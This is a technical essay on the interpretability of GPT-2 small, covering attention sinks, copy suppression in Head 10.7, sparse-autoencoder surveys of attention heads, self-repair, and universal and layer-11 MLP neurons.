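In April 2026, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel explained how GPT-2 small turns this vector into a sink, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*. Their account starts from the biases in the queries and keys. With xᵢ and xⱼ as the normalised streams at positions i and j, the attention score before the division by 8 is:

qᵢ·kⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) + (W_Q xᵢ)·b_K + b_Q·(W_K xⱼ) + b_Q·b_K

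The two terms with the key bias, b_K, are the same for every j. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so these terms can't favour any position. The term (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ) depends on both positions and measures how well the query from i matches the key from j. The remaining term, b_Q·(W_K xⱼ), depends only on the position receiving attention. If it is large for the first position, every later token attends there more, whatever its own query contains.

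The expansion also explains why Dial found that most queries in Head 7.0 give the first position a negative score. The negative part comes from the key bias, which lowers every position's score equally, so the first position can still have the highest score.

The first token needs a fairly large advantage in score. Suppose a head at the 40th token gives equal scores to all positions except the first. For the first to receive 56% of the attention, its score must be about 31 higher than the others, or 3.9 higher after the division by 8.

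To find where this advantage comes from, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel ran the first MLP on each position vector alone and added the result to that vector:

EPE(j) = pⱼ + MLP₀(pⱼ)

The effective positional encoding of the first position has three extreme coordinates, 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In almost every layer, the query bias and key weights together give these coordinates unusually large weights, so b_Q·(W_K xⱼ) is large for the first position and raises its attention score. The other positions lack the extreme coordinates, and their transformed vectors produce keys that point away from the query bias, which lowers their scores.

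The formula, which leaves out layer 0's attention and LayerNorm, captures most of the signal but not all of it. When the researchers compared it with the change that the first position vector causes in the whole layer's output, the median cosine similarity was 0.76, where 1 would mean the same direction.

### Ten runs of the model

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel then altered each part of the proposed mechanism. They used 300 inputs, 100 each from film reviews, mathematics problems and Python code, and cut them all to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half paid to the first position, across all heads in layers 3 to 10. If each token spread its attention evenly, this average would be 0.034.

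| Change to the model | Attention to the first position | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Swap the EPE directions of positions one and two | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap their raw position directions instead | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Remove the first token's embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
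| Skip every MLP block | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights for the three coordinates | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100% |

Attention to the first token clearly depends on its position rather than on which token it is. Removing the token's embedding barely changes the attention it receives, but replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduces that attention below what an even spread would give. The test on the key weights is also convincing, because using three random coordinates instead had no effect.

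Two of the other results are weaker evidence. Skipping all twelve MLP blocks badly damages the model, so the fall to 0.283 can't be attributed to the first block alone. Each swap exchanged only the part of the first MLP's output that lay along the chosen direction. If little of the output lay along the raw position vector, the raw swap changed little and would have left the sink intact in any case.

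### What the mechanism leaves open

Without query biases, the first position still gets 0.251 of the attention, about seven times what an even spread would give it. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel attribute this to secondary contributors that they haven't identified. One candidate is the matching term, (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ). Dial found that residual streams at different later positions resemble one another, often with a cosine similarity above 0.5. If W_Q carries what they share into every query, that shared part could act as a second query bias. Removing it along with b_Q would test this.

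The averages also leave out layers 0 to 2 and layer 11, which hold 48 of the 144 heads, because earlier work had found weaker sinks there. In Dial's results, slightly raising coordinate 447 at the first position, just after LayerNorm, increased attention to that position in 99.9% of the cases examined across layers 4 to 11. So heads in layer 11 respond to the coordinate too, but this doesn't explain why their sinks are weaker.

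The two accounts also differ on which MLP matters most. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel trace the extreme coordinates to MLP 0 and say later MLPs process position in a similar way but more weakly. Dial attributes the growth of coordinate 447 mainly to the layer 2 MLP. Both could be right if MLP 0 makes the coordinate stand out and the layer 2 MLP then enlarges it. Disabling the layer 2 MLP only at the first position would show how much the sink depends on that growth.

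The mechanism also does not carry over to language models in general, since many models have sinks but no query biases. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in some larger models, massive activations appear when a single input channel to one MLP block passes a threshold.

### A resting state for idle heads

The mechanism explains how GPT-2 small produces a sink but not why training favoured one. A common proposal is that heads need a way to do nothing. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight, but it can attend to a position whose value vector is close to zero. If it puts 90% of its attention there, it writes only about a tenth of what it otherwise would.

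GPT-2 small has the properties this would require. Dial found that the first position's value vectors are much shorter than those of other positions in the middle layers. Its keys are also short, but a short key can still produce a high attention score if it points in the same direction as the queries. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same combination of short keys and close alignment with the queries.

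Examples of heads that are active on some inputs and dormant on others come from larger models. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports a head in Llama 2 7B that attends mostly to the sink on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends to an apostrophe when one has just occurred and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. The head's value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the marker.

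*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model put real weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero, and the model would have nothing to average at the trigger. It must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at some position. If the attention weights don't have to add up to 1, the task needs no sink. The proof applies to GPT-2 small only to the extent that its heads do tasks of this kind.

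Training experiments also support the proposal. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models. Their measure of how many heads have sinks was 46.0% in the standard version. Giving each head a gate that could reduce its output depending on the current token's representation lowered this to 6.4%, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. Gates with fixed settings lowered it only to 41.3%, which suggests that sinks are mostly unnecessary when a head can adjust its output for each token in another way.

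A head with a sink isn't always idle, though. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image models. Some had value vectors near zero, while others had vectors of normal length and added the same information to many positions. In GPT-2 small, the first position can't gather information from later tokens, so a sink of the second kind could add little more than a constant. Zeroing the first position's value vector in one head at a time would show which heads depend on that constant.

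Sun, Chen and colleagues argue that the constant is useful in itself. They trained small GPT-2 models, including one in which each head had an extra learned key and value that belonged to no token. Most attention went to the extra pair, the massive activations disappeared, and the model performed as well as the standard one. An extra key and value made entirely of zeros did not remove the massive activations. This may not count against the resting-state proposal, even though attending to a zero value lets a head write nothing. A zero key always scores zero, so a head could put most of its attention there only by pushing the scores of all real tokens well below zero.

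### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that attending to the first token benefits the model as a whole. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers their representations can become too similar to tell apart. Attention to a nearly empty first position slows the mixing. On this view, deeper models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks.

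In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first position at least 80% of their attention rose from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters, close to the size of GPT-2 small. Those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no attention sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, although their losses were similar.

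In their most direct test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread further through the other tokens' representations when they removed the start marker. But it may have spread further simply because removing the marker breaks the model. When they removed it for one of their own small models, which had always seen a marker in training, the model's loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

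The effect of text length is also in dispute. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens hardly changed the share of sinks (42.1% and 46.0%). When they trained only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards, the share fell to 13.0%. They conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text, which matters less if a model never has to predict from a short context. OpenAI trained GPT-2 small on inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, including predictions from the short contexts at the start of each, so it should have sinks under both accounts.

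The proposals are compatible, since a resting head also mixes very little. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink. But a sink can form without massive activations. When Dial retrained GPT-2 with a separate learned vector for the first position in each layer, a sink formed even though every coordinate at that position stayed between −3 and 3.

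### How the first position distorts measurements

Whatever its purpose, the attention sink can make averages over positions misleading. For example, a head at the 501st token might put 60% of its attention on the first token and 40% on the previous one. Its average attention distance would be about 300 tokens, so it would look like a long-range head, even though it may take all its useful information from the previous token.

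Averages of activations have the same problem. If coordinate 447 is 3,000 at the first of 64 positions and near zero at the rest, its average is about 47, which no position has. A researcher who ablates the stream by inserting this average gives every position an abnormal input. Averaging each position separately avoids this.

The distortion can be worse for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are usually trained to reduce squared error. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 3,000 at the first position and 100 at each of the other 63. The first position then accounts for 93% of the total squared length. An SAE could use one feature to reproduce the nearly constant vector at the first position, miss half the squared length at every other position, and still capture 97% of the total.

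Researchers can leave the first position out of training and scoring, or rescale every vector to the same length. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues (2024) rescaled the inputs to their SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which they ran on 64 tokens at a time. Rescaling keeps the first position from counting more than any other, but it also removes the original lengths, which may carry information.

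Researchers can safely leave the first position out of their statistics, but deleting its large activations may damage the model. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, perplexity became infinite. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 when they set the activations to their average values instead.

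## Attention heads without a settled role

A head can attend to the first position when it is inactive, but that doesn't explain what it does when it attends elsewhere. Head 10.7 has the most complete explanation of any head in GPT-2 small. On sentences like the milk prompt, it lowers the logit of the right name, which looks like a fault. McDougall and colleagues showed that this is a side effect of copy suppression, which the head performs on all kinds of text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already occurred in the text, the head lowers that token's logit.

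### How Head 10.7 suppresses copies

Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", the model leans towards repeating " love" by layer 10. At " and", Head 10.7 attends back to " love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for " war". In a sentence about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess" passwords, the head lowers the logit of " Adobe" in the same way.

The head's weights contain both halves of this mechanism. Let e(t) be the output of MLP 0 for token t, and u(s) the row for token s in the table that produces the logits. Leaving LayerNorm aside, a head that attends only to t changes the logit of s by:

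u(s)·W_O W_V e(t)

McDougall and colleagues computed this for every pair of tokens. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as " of" and " the".

The other half concerns where the head attends. If the model is about to predict s, its stream contains something close to u(s), and the match with an earlier token t is:

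(W_Q u(s))·(W_K e(t))

For 95.72% of tokens, the best match out of all 50,257 was the same token. A head that looked for copies of the current token might also do well, since GPT-2 uses one table for input and output. But the matches became much worse when McDougall and colleagues replaced u(s) with e(s), which represents s as the current token. The head therefore searches for the token that the model predicts next.

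Copy suppression also appears on web text. Half of the head's reduction in loss comes from 5% of predictions, and in a sample of these, 80% were copy suppression. A prediction counted only if a token from the text was among the model's ten leading predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens it lowered most.

### What the 76.9% measures

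The best-known figure for Head 10.7 comes from a replacement test. McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head writes except copy suppression, in two steps:

1. At each position, they kept what the head took from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly there, and replaced the rest with averages.
2. From each contribution they kept, they retained only the part that directly lowers the logit of the token it came from.

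They then compared the model's predictions with the originals, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The share explained is:

1 − (average KL with only copy suppression left) / (average KL with the head's direct effect averaged out)

If averaging out the head gave a KL divergence of 0.0100 and restricting it gave 0.00231, the restricted head would account for 76.9% of the full head's effect, which is the share measured on OpenWebText.

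The second step causes most of the shortfall. Used alone, the first step preserved 95.2% of the effect and the second only 81.1%. One reason is that the second step discards the head's suppression of related words, such as " prison" after "prisons". In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. In those cases, the most suppressed token was usually another form of the same word.

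The result also depends on the measure. The restricted head reproduced 82% of the head's average benefit to the loss, but only 45% of its effect on the loss when increases and decreases were not allowed to cancel. KL divergence, the measure behind the 76.9% figure, gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Raising the true token's probability from 0.1% to 0.2% cuts the loss by 0.69 nats but hardly changes the KL divergence. The test also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in layers 9 to 11, so 76.9% is weaker evidence than it would be if an unrelated head scored zero.

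More importantly, the test keeps the head's real attention weights on the tokens that pass the filter, so it doesn't check whether copy suppression predicts how strongly the head attends to them. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only how strongly the stream predicted each earlier token, they recovered 25% of the effect. Including related words and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token raised this to 61%. Many of the worst remaining failures involved capitalised words. Part of the query that doesn't point towards any predicted token also affects the attention, and nobody has worked out what it represents.

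It's also unclear why training produced the head. Removing its direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may have formed to reduce confident mistakes. It may instead have formed to correct crude copying by earlier heads.

### A survey of all 144 heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to find at least a rough description of every head. They joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers, before W_O mixes them, and trained an SAE on it. Each feature direction dᵢ then has 12 slices of 64 numbers, one for each head. Head k's share of feature i is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all 12:

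hᵢₖ = |dᵢₖ| / Σⱼ |dᵢⱼ|

If one head's slice is six times as long as each of the other eleven, that head's share is 6/17, or about 35%. For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the largest shares and read the texts that activated them most.

| Layers | Typical features | Loss recovered by the SAEs | Features the readers could interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens, token pairs, some verbs and parts of names | 78–99% | 77–97% |
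| 4–9 | Families of verbs, reasoning phrases, relations of time and distance | 76–88% | 60–97% |
| 10–11 | Tense and counterfactuals, then mostly grammar and token pairs | 85–89% | 63–80% |

The features became more abstract through the middle layers and less so at the end. The last column is based on 30 random features per layer. Layer 8 was worst on both measures.

For 14 heads, all ten features examined were closely related. Kissane and colleagues concluded that the other 130 heads, about 90% of the total, do at least two different tasks. They checked one of these, Head 10.2, without using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8", and also completes the random characters at the end of web addresses. Ablating it raised the loss on both tasks more than ablating any other head in layer 10.

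They were cautious about the rest. A head whose ten features are related may still have other roles, and ten features that look unrelated may share a theme too abstract for the reader to notice. In head 10.7, for example, features for suppressing " love", " Adobe" and " Beijing" would seem unrelated to someone who didn't already know about copy suppression. The 90% is therefore an estimate based on one person's reading, and they tested only one head directly.

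### Why the feature lists are weaker evidence

The account of Head 10.7 gives a rule that covers almost the whole vocabulary and measures how much of the head's effect remains when only the rule is left. The survey's list of ten features per head includes no such rule or measurement, and the survey doesn't measure what share of a head's output those features supply. The ranking uses only the SAE's weights, so a feature active once in a million tokens can outrank one active in every sentence. Kissane and colleagues also say they don't explain where the attention patterns come from.

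The lists are more useful as a source of hypotheses. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads in layer 5, and Nanda had asked why the model needs so many. The top features of 5.1 were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row had occurred before. On random repeated tokens, the average attention of 5.1 to the correct token rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the matching stretch grew longer, while 5.5 started at about 0.7 with a single matching token. Kissane and colleagues then took long matches from real text and changed a token so that only one token still matched. Attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05 in 5.1 but stayed at 0.43 in 5.5. The two heads therefore differ at least in how long a match they need.

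The features also suggested how the name circuit encodes the position of the repeated name, a question Wang and colleagues had left open. In layer 5, the most important features distinguished names before " and" from names after it. Kissane and colleagues patched in attention outputs from sentences with different names and extra filler text, but with the repeated name on the same side of " and". This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zeroing those outputs. Patching in outputs from sentences that differed only in having " alongside" instead of " and" preserved 43%. The drop counts against a general signal such as "second name in the sentence", though the remaining 43% suggests that " and" isn't the only clue.

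### When several heads share a role

A single head may also be the wrong unit to study. For example, one head might raise the logits of " Mary" and " Smith", while another raises " Mary" but lowers " Smith". Together they raise only " Mary", and a researcher who described each head separately would miss this. Researchers call this attention superposition. Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE per layer rather than one per head, partly to find features spread over several heads.

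*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic for examining attention heads, reports that no one has confirmed a case in a real language model of several heads sharing a function that none performs alone. GPT-2 small's name movers aren't an example, since each copies names on its own.

An attention head can write in up to 64 dimensions, so it can use a different direction for each of several roles. An MLP neuron, by contrast, always writes the same vector, so if it responds to both years and brackets, later layers need other neurons to tell which one is present. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that joins the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of split words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. Its queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each behaviour. The researchers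 have not yet split the head into three simpler heads that together reproduce it, which would be a stricter test.

### Self-repair

Other components also make up for ablated heads outside the name task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this on ordinary text in several model families, including GPT-2 small. They replaced one head's output with its output on an unrelated text and compared two changes:

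self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head that had been increasing the correct token's logit sometimes even made that logit rise. Rushing and Nanda found no single cause. The final LayerNorm accounts for roughly 30% of the self-repair, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, and LayerNorm then scales up what remains.

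Some MLP neurons also compensate for a removed head because they no longer oppose it. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect on a given token, but they vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

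When the name movers are ablated, the model predicts the right name less strongly, so the copy suppression heads, 10.7 and 11.10, suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair among later heads on the name task to these two heads. The two also compensate for each other, because 11.10 suppresses a token less when 10.7 has already suppressed it.

The backup name movers attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so when the name movers are ablated, the backups attend to the name more and copy it. Rushing and Nanda also found these heads copying names on general text with nothing ablated. "Backup" therefore describes what they do on one task, and they may be ordinary name-copying heads that usually copy less because other heads have already copied the name.

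Backup heads would fit a broader idea that many layers refine the current prediction, so a later component can do a job an earlier one has left undone. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. But previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to have replacements, so the idea can't cover every head. Nanda's earlier suggestion, that dropout leads models to develop backups, can't be the whole explanation because Pythia models trained without dropout also show self-repair.

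For heads known only from the survey, a small ablation effect is therefore ambiguous.

### Why a head attends where it does

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. Part of the difficulty is that an attention score depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions, so 20,000 possible features at each position give 400 million possible pairs. Tokens also compete for attention, so a high score matters only if others are lower.

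*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) attempts to describe the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads with readable rules. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each head's output and used the weights to find pairs of tokens that activate the SAE's features. For example, one feature in layer 0 is active at " then" when "If" occurred earlier. Most features could be described well with about 100 such rules each, although the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, since the rules only had to separate a feature's strongest activations from cases where it was inactive.

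Other rules are harder to see in a list of examples. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://", but an earlier "twitter" draws the head's attention away and weakens the activation. Friedman and colleagues found signs of rules like this, which depend on a token being absent, in over a quarter of features. A feature in Head 0.10 becomes more active the more often " games" has occurred, in effect counting it. Someone reading only the top examples would probably describe these features as "web addresses" and "games".

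*Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* (2024) tries to explain the attention pattern itself. For layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, it trains one transcoder for the queries and another for the keys, each with 2,400 features. They are trained to reproduce where the heads attend, so they can ignore differences among scores too low to matter. Of the 69 million combinations of query feature, key feature and head, the method can keep only 25,000 to 51,000 and still reproduce the attention patterns closely.

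In layer 10, the same pair of features contributed most to the attention from Heads 10.0 and 10.7 to names. Head 10.0 copies names and Head 10.7 suppresses them, so they may attend for similar reasons and differ mainly in what they write. But the pair only connects names in general with positions where a name is likely, and doesn't explain why the heads attend to " Mary" over " John". Other query features also directed attention to names, each affecting the heads to a different degree, which might be why the model has several name movers. The researchers couldn't interpret many of the remaining features. One that was active on a large share of tokens directed several heads to the first position, so the query biases aren't the only source of the attention sink.

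Newer tools have so far worked better on individual examples than on whole heads. Lee and colleagues split the query-key space into a few interpretable parts, some of which represent categories of meaning, and attribute attention scores to them. *HeadVis* combines attention patterns with the feature pairs that contribute to them. For the year-joining head in Claude Haiku 3.5, the pairs suggested a rule covering all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

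Another head in the same model attended from " Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The text was about Zambia, and an earlier head had written features related to Zambia at the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The head seems to link a place to something that doesn't belong with it. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed five cities and named a country, it attended from the country to the one foreign city more than to any of the others. Many of its examples from ordinary text don't fit this rule. GPT-2 small's later heads could be just as hard to interpret from the tokens alone, since its early heads also move information between positions.

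### How a token finds its earlier copies

Duplicate-token heads seem simpler, because they only have to attend from a repeated token to an earlier copy. McDougall and colleagues found that the weights of Head 3.0 match identical tokens, but that does not answer Nanda's question of what stops a token from matching itself.

Suppose the head scores tokens identical to the current one 6 higher than all others, after the division by 8. At the first " John", 30 tokens into a text, the head would put 93% of its attention on that " John". If one of the 29 earlier tokens were also " John", the two copies would get 48% each. Later layers might still detect the repeat, because the head's output would mix information from two positions. Alternatively, the head might use position to lower the current token's score. Wang and colleagues saw these heads attend from the second name to the first, which is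 evidence for some such penalty but doesn't show how it works.

Heads 0.1 and 0.10 are the best heads to study. The residual stream entering layer 0 contains only token embeddings and position vectors, so a researcher could calculate exactly how much each contributes to the attention score at the current token and at its earlier copy. Head 3.0 is harder to analyze because three earlier layers have already changed its input.

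### Heads without a tested account on ordinary text

Head 10.7 is the only head that meets the standard McDougall and colleagues set, which is a stated rule and a measurement of how well that rule replaces the head on ordinary text. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 have a tested difference in behaviour but no such measurement. The evidence for the other 31 heads in the circuits described earlier comes mostly from narrow tasks or from one part of their weights.

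That leaves 110 heads. Of these, 44 are in layers 0 to 3, where researchers have at least measured how some of them use position or favour particular token pairs. The other 66 are in layers 4 to 11:

| Layer | Heads outside the circuits described earlier |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0–4.3, 4.5–4.10 |
| 5 | 5.0, 5.2–5.4, 5.6, 5.7, 5.10 |
| 6 | 6.0–6.8, 6.10, 6.11 |
| 7 | 7.0, 7.1, 7.4–7.8, 7.11 |
| 8 | 8.0–8.5, 8.7, 8.9 |
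| 9 | 9.2–9.5, 9.8, 9.10, 9.11 |
| 10 | 10.3–10.5, 10.8, 10.9, 10.11 |
| 11 | 11.0, 11.1, 11.3–11.8, 11.11 |

For most of these heads, the survey's label is the only description of the whole head. Some labels are specific enough to test. For example, all ten top features for Head 8.1 involved copying an earlier preposition, such as " with" or " from". A researcher could test this label by keeping only the part of the head's output that comes from earlier prepositions and raises the same preposition's logit, then measuring how much of the head's effect on web text remains.

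## The middle and late MLP neurons

Layers 4 to 11 contain those 66 heads and also 24,576 MLP neurons, too many for one person to look through as Krzyzanowski did with the heads. Researchers have instead searched for neurons that reappear in retrained copies of the model, tried to read layer 11 as a program, and used other language models to label neurons in bulk.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

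A neuron that appears in every training run is more likely to do something useful than one that appears in only one run, which may be an accident of the random initialization. It may also be easier to interpret. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across five copies of GPT-2 small, which a Stanford group had trained from different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through all five copies. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

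With 36,864 candidates to choose from, even a neuron with no real counterpart may have a fairly good match. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this by searching again among random mixtures of each layer's neurons:

excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among mixtures

A neuron counted as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.85, against 0.25 for mixtures, scores 0.60 and passes. In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons passed, or about 1,530. The share was only 1.23% in GPT-2 medium and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but size can't fully explain the difference, because Pythia-160M is close to GPT-2 small in size.

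*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed the same five copies through training, comparing them two at a time on 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. This share depends heavily on the threshold used, with 0.4 giving 11.33% and 0.6 giving 2.41%. Universal neurons in layers 10 and 11 were the most stable, with more than 90% still universal at the next checkpoint.

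Zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing the others. Nandan and colleagues describe the comparison group as all the non-universal neurons and report that zeroing them had little effect. Taken literally, this would mean that GPT-2 small runs almost normally on about 6% of its neurons, which is hard to believe when removing a single late MLP block does measurable damage. The result would make more sense if the two groups were the same size. Zeroing universal neurons also did the most damage in the first layer, so the result is weaker evidence about neurons in later layers.

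Neither study included the weights that OpenAI released. We can use the percentages to estimate roughly how many recurring neurons GPT-2 small has, but not to identify them.

### Neuron families

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons with several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, for example by whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the labels explain. Most of their examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, so the layer numbers may not carry over to GPT-2 small.

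The most common neurons are active on one particular word or piece of a word, and are mostly in the first two layers. They include neurons for 18 of the 26 letters, each active on its letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with it. Other neurons depend on the previous token, such as one that is active after any token with a comma, and are most common in layers 4 to 6. Neurons for grammar, such as negation, plurals and verb forms, appear at all depths. Others are active on topics or kinds of text, including medical abstracts and places in Canada.

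In the later layers, what a neuron writes is often clearer than what activates it. Nearly all the universal neurons there have one of three effects on the logits:

- Prediction neurons raise a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050.
- Suppression neurons lower such a set, for example all tokens with an opening bracket.
- Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

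In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the model, and suppression neurons increase sharply at the very end. Oddly, a neuron that suppresses years is active far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it is active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many such neurons together give a better estimate than any one alone. Head 10.7 similarly lowers the logits of tokens the model already predicts.

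Some neurons act through other components. In GPT-2 medium, neuron 4.3594 (layer 4, neuron 3594) makes Head 5.0 attend more to the first position, which in effect switches the head off. A few last-layer neurons change the model's confidence through the final LayerNorm.

These families cover only about 4% of the neurons. For most of the rest, the inputs to the neuron follow a bell curve, without the rare, strong responses expected from a neuron with one specific trigger. Even the universal neurons may have more than one role. Several often share a trigger, but few have duplicate weights, so they may respond to the same common word and to different rare ones.

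### Layer 11 as a program

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026) tries to describe a whole MLP block at once. It names 27 of the 3,072 neurons in layer 11, puts them in four groups, and leaves the other 3,040 or so as opaque.

| Group | Neurons | Proposed role | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 7 | Each is active on a different aspect of ordinary text | Not reported |
| Core | 5 | Raise common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma | +0.2% |
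| Differentiators | 10 | Lower wrong candidates and repair split words | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect the boundaries of paragraphs and clauses | −0.3% |

The consensus neurons are active on most tokens. For example, neuron 11.2 is active on words that continue a clause, such as "and" and "but", and 11.2600 is active on dates, names and currency signs. The other 20 are the "exception" neurons. The most important one for the account is 11.2123, which is in the Core group.

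An earlier study, Balogh's *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (March 2026), found that 11.2123 was active on 94.7% of tokens when none of the seven consensus neurons was active, and on 0.5% when all seven were. To check whether any similar set of neurons would show this, Balogh drew 1,000 random sets, each with seven often-active neurons and one rarely active one. The widest gap among them was 53.5 percentage points, compared with 94.3 for the real set. An untrained GPT-2 showed no gap, so the pattern comes from training.

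Balogh reads the block as a short program that counts the active consensus neurons. If few are active, the text is unusual, and the exception neurons act. The Core resets the prediction towards common words, the Differentiators remove bad candidates and the Specialists mark boundaries. If most consensus neurons are active, the block should leave the prediction alone. The opaque neurons make further adjustments in either case.

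The outputs of the groups add up almost exactly to the block's real output. The same would be true of any other way of grouping the neurons, because an MLP block's output is a sum over its neurons, but Balogh presents it as a strength of the method.

### Whether the block hurts

The study's most striking result is that the block seems to make predictions worse on most tokens. Balogh compared the probability of the true next token with and without the block on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text:

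| Consensus neurons active | Tokens | Average change in probability from the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +0.187 |
| 1 | 913 | +0.094 |
| 2 | 3,051 | +0.045 |
| 3 | 6,283 | +0.030 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.004 |
| 6 | 69,625 | −0.014 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −0.020 |

The last three rows cover 89% of the tokens. Across all rows, the block lowers the true token's probability by about 0.01 on average. Balogh concludes that the block is counterproductive when at least five consensus neurons are active, and suggests that skipping it when all seven are active would save computation and improve predictions.

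However, OpenAI trained the model to lower its loss, which isn't the same as raising the average probability. Suppose two true tokens have probabilities of 60% and 1% without the block, and 54% and 2% with it. The average probability falls from 30.5% to 28%, but the average loss also falls, from 2.56 to 2.26 nats, because doubling the small probability lowers the loss more than cutting the large one by a tenth raises it.

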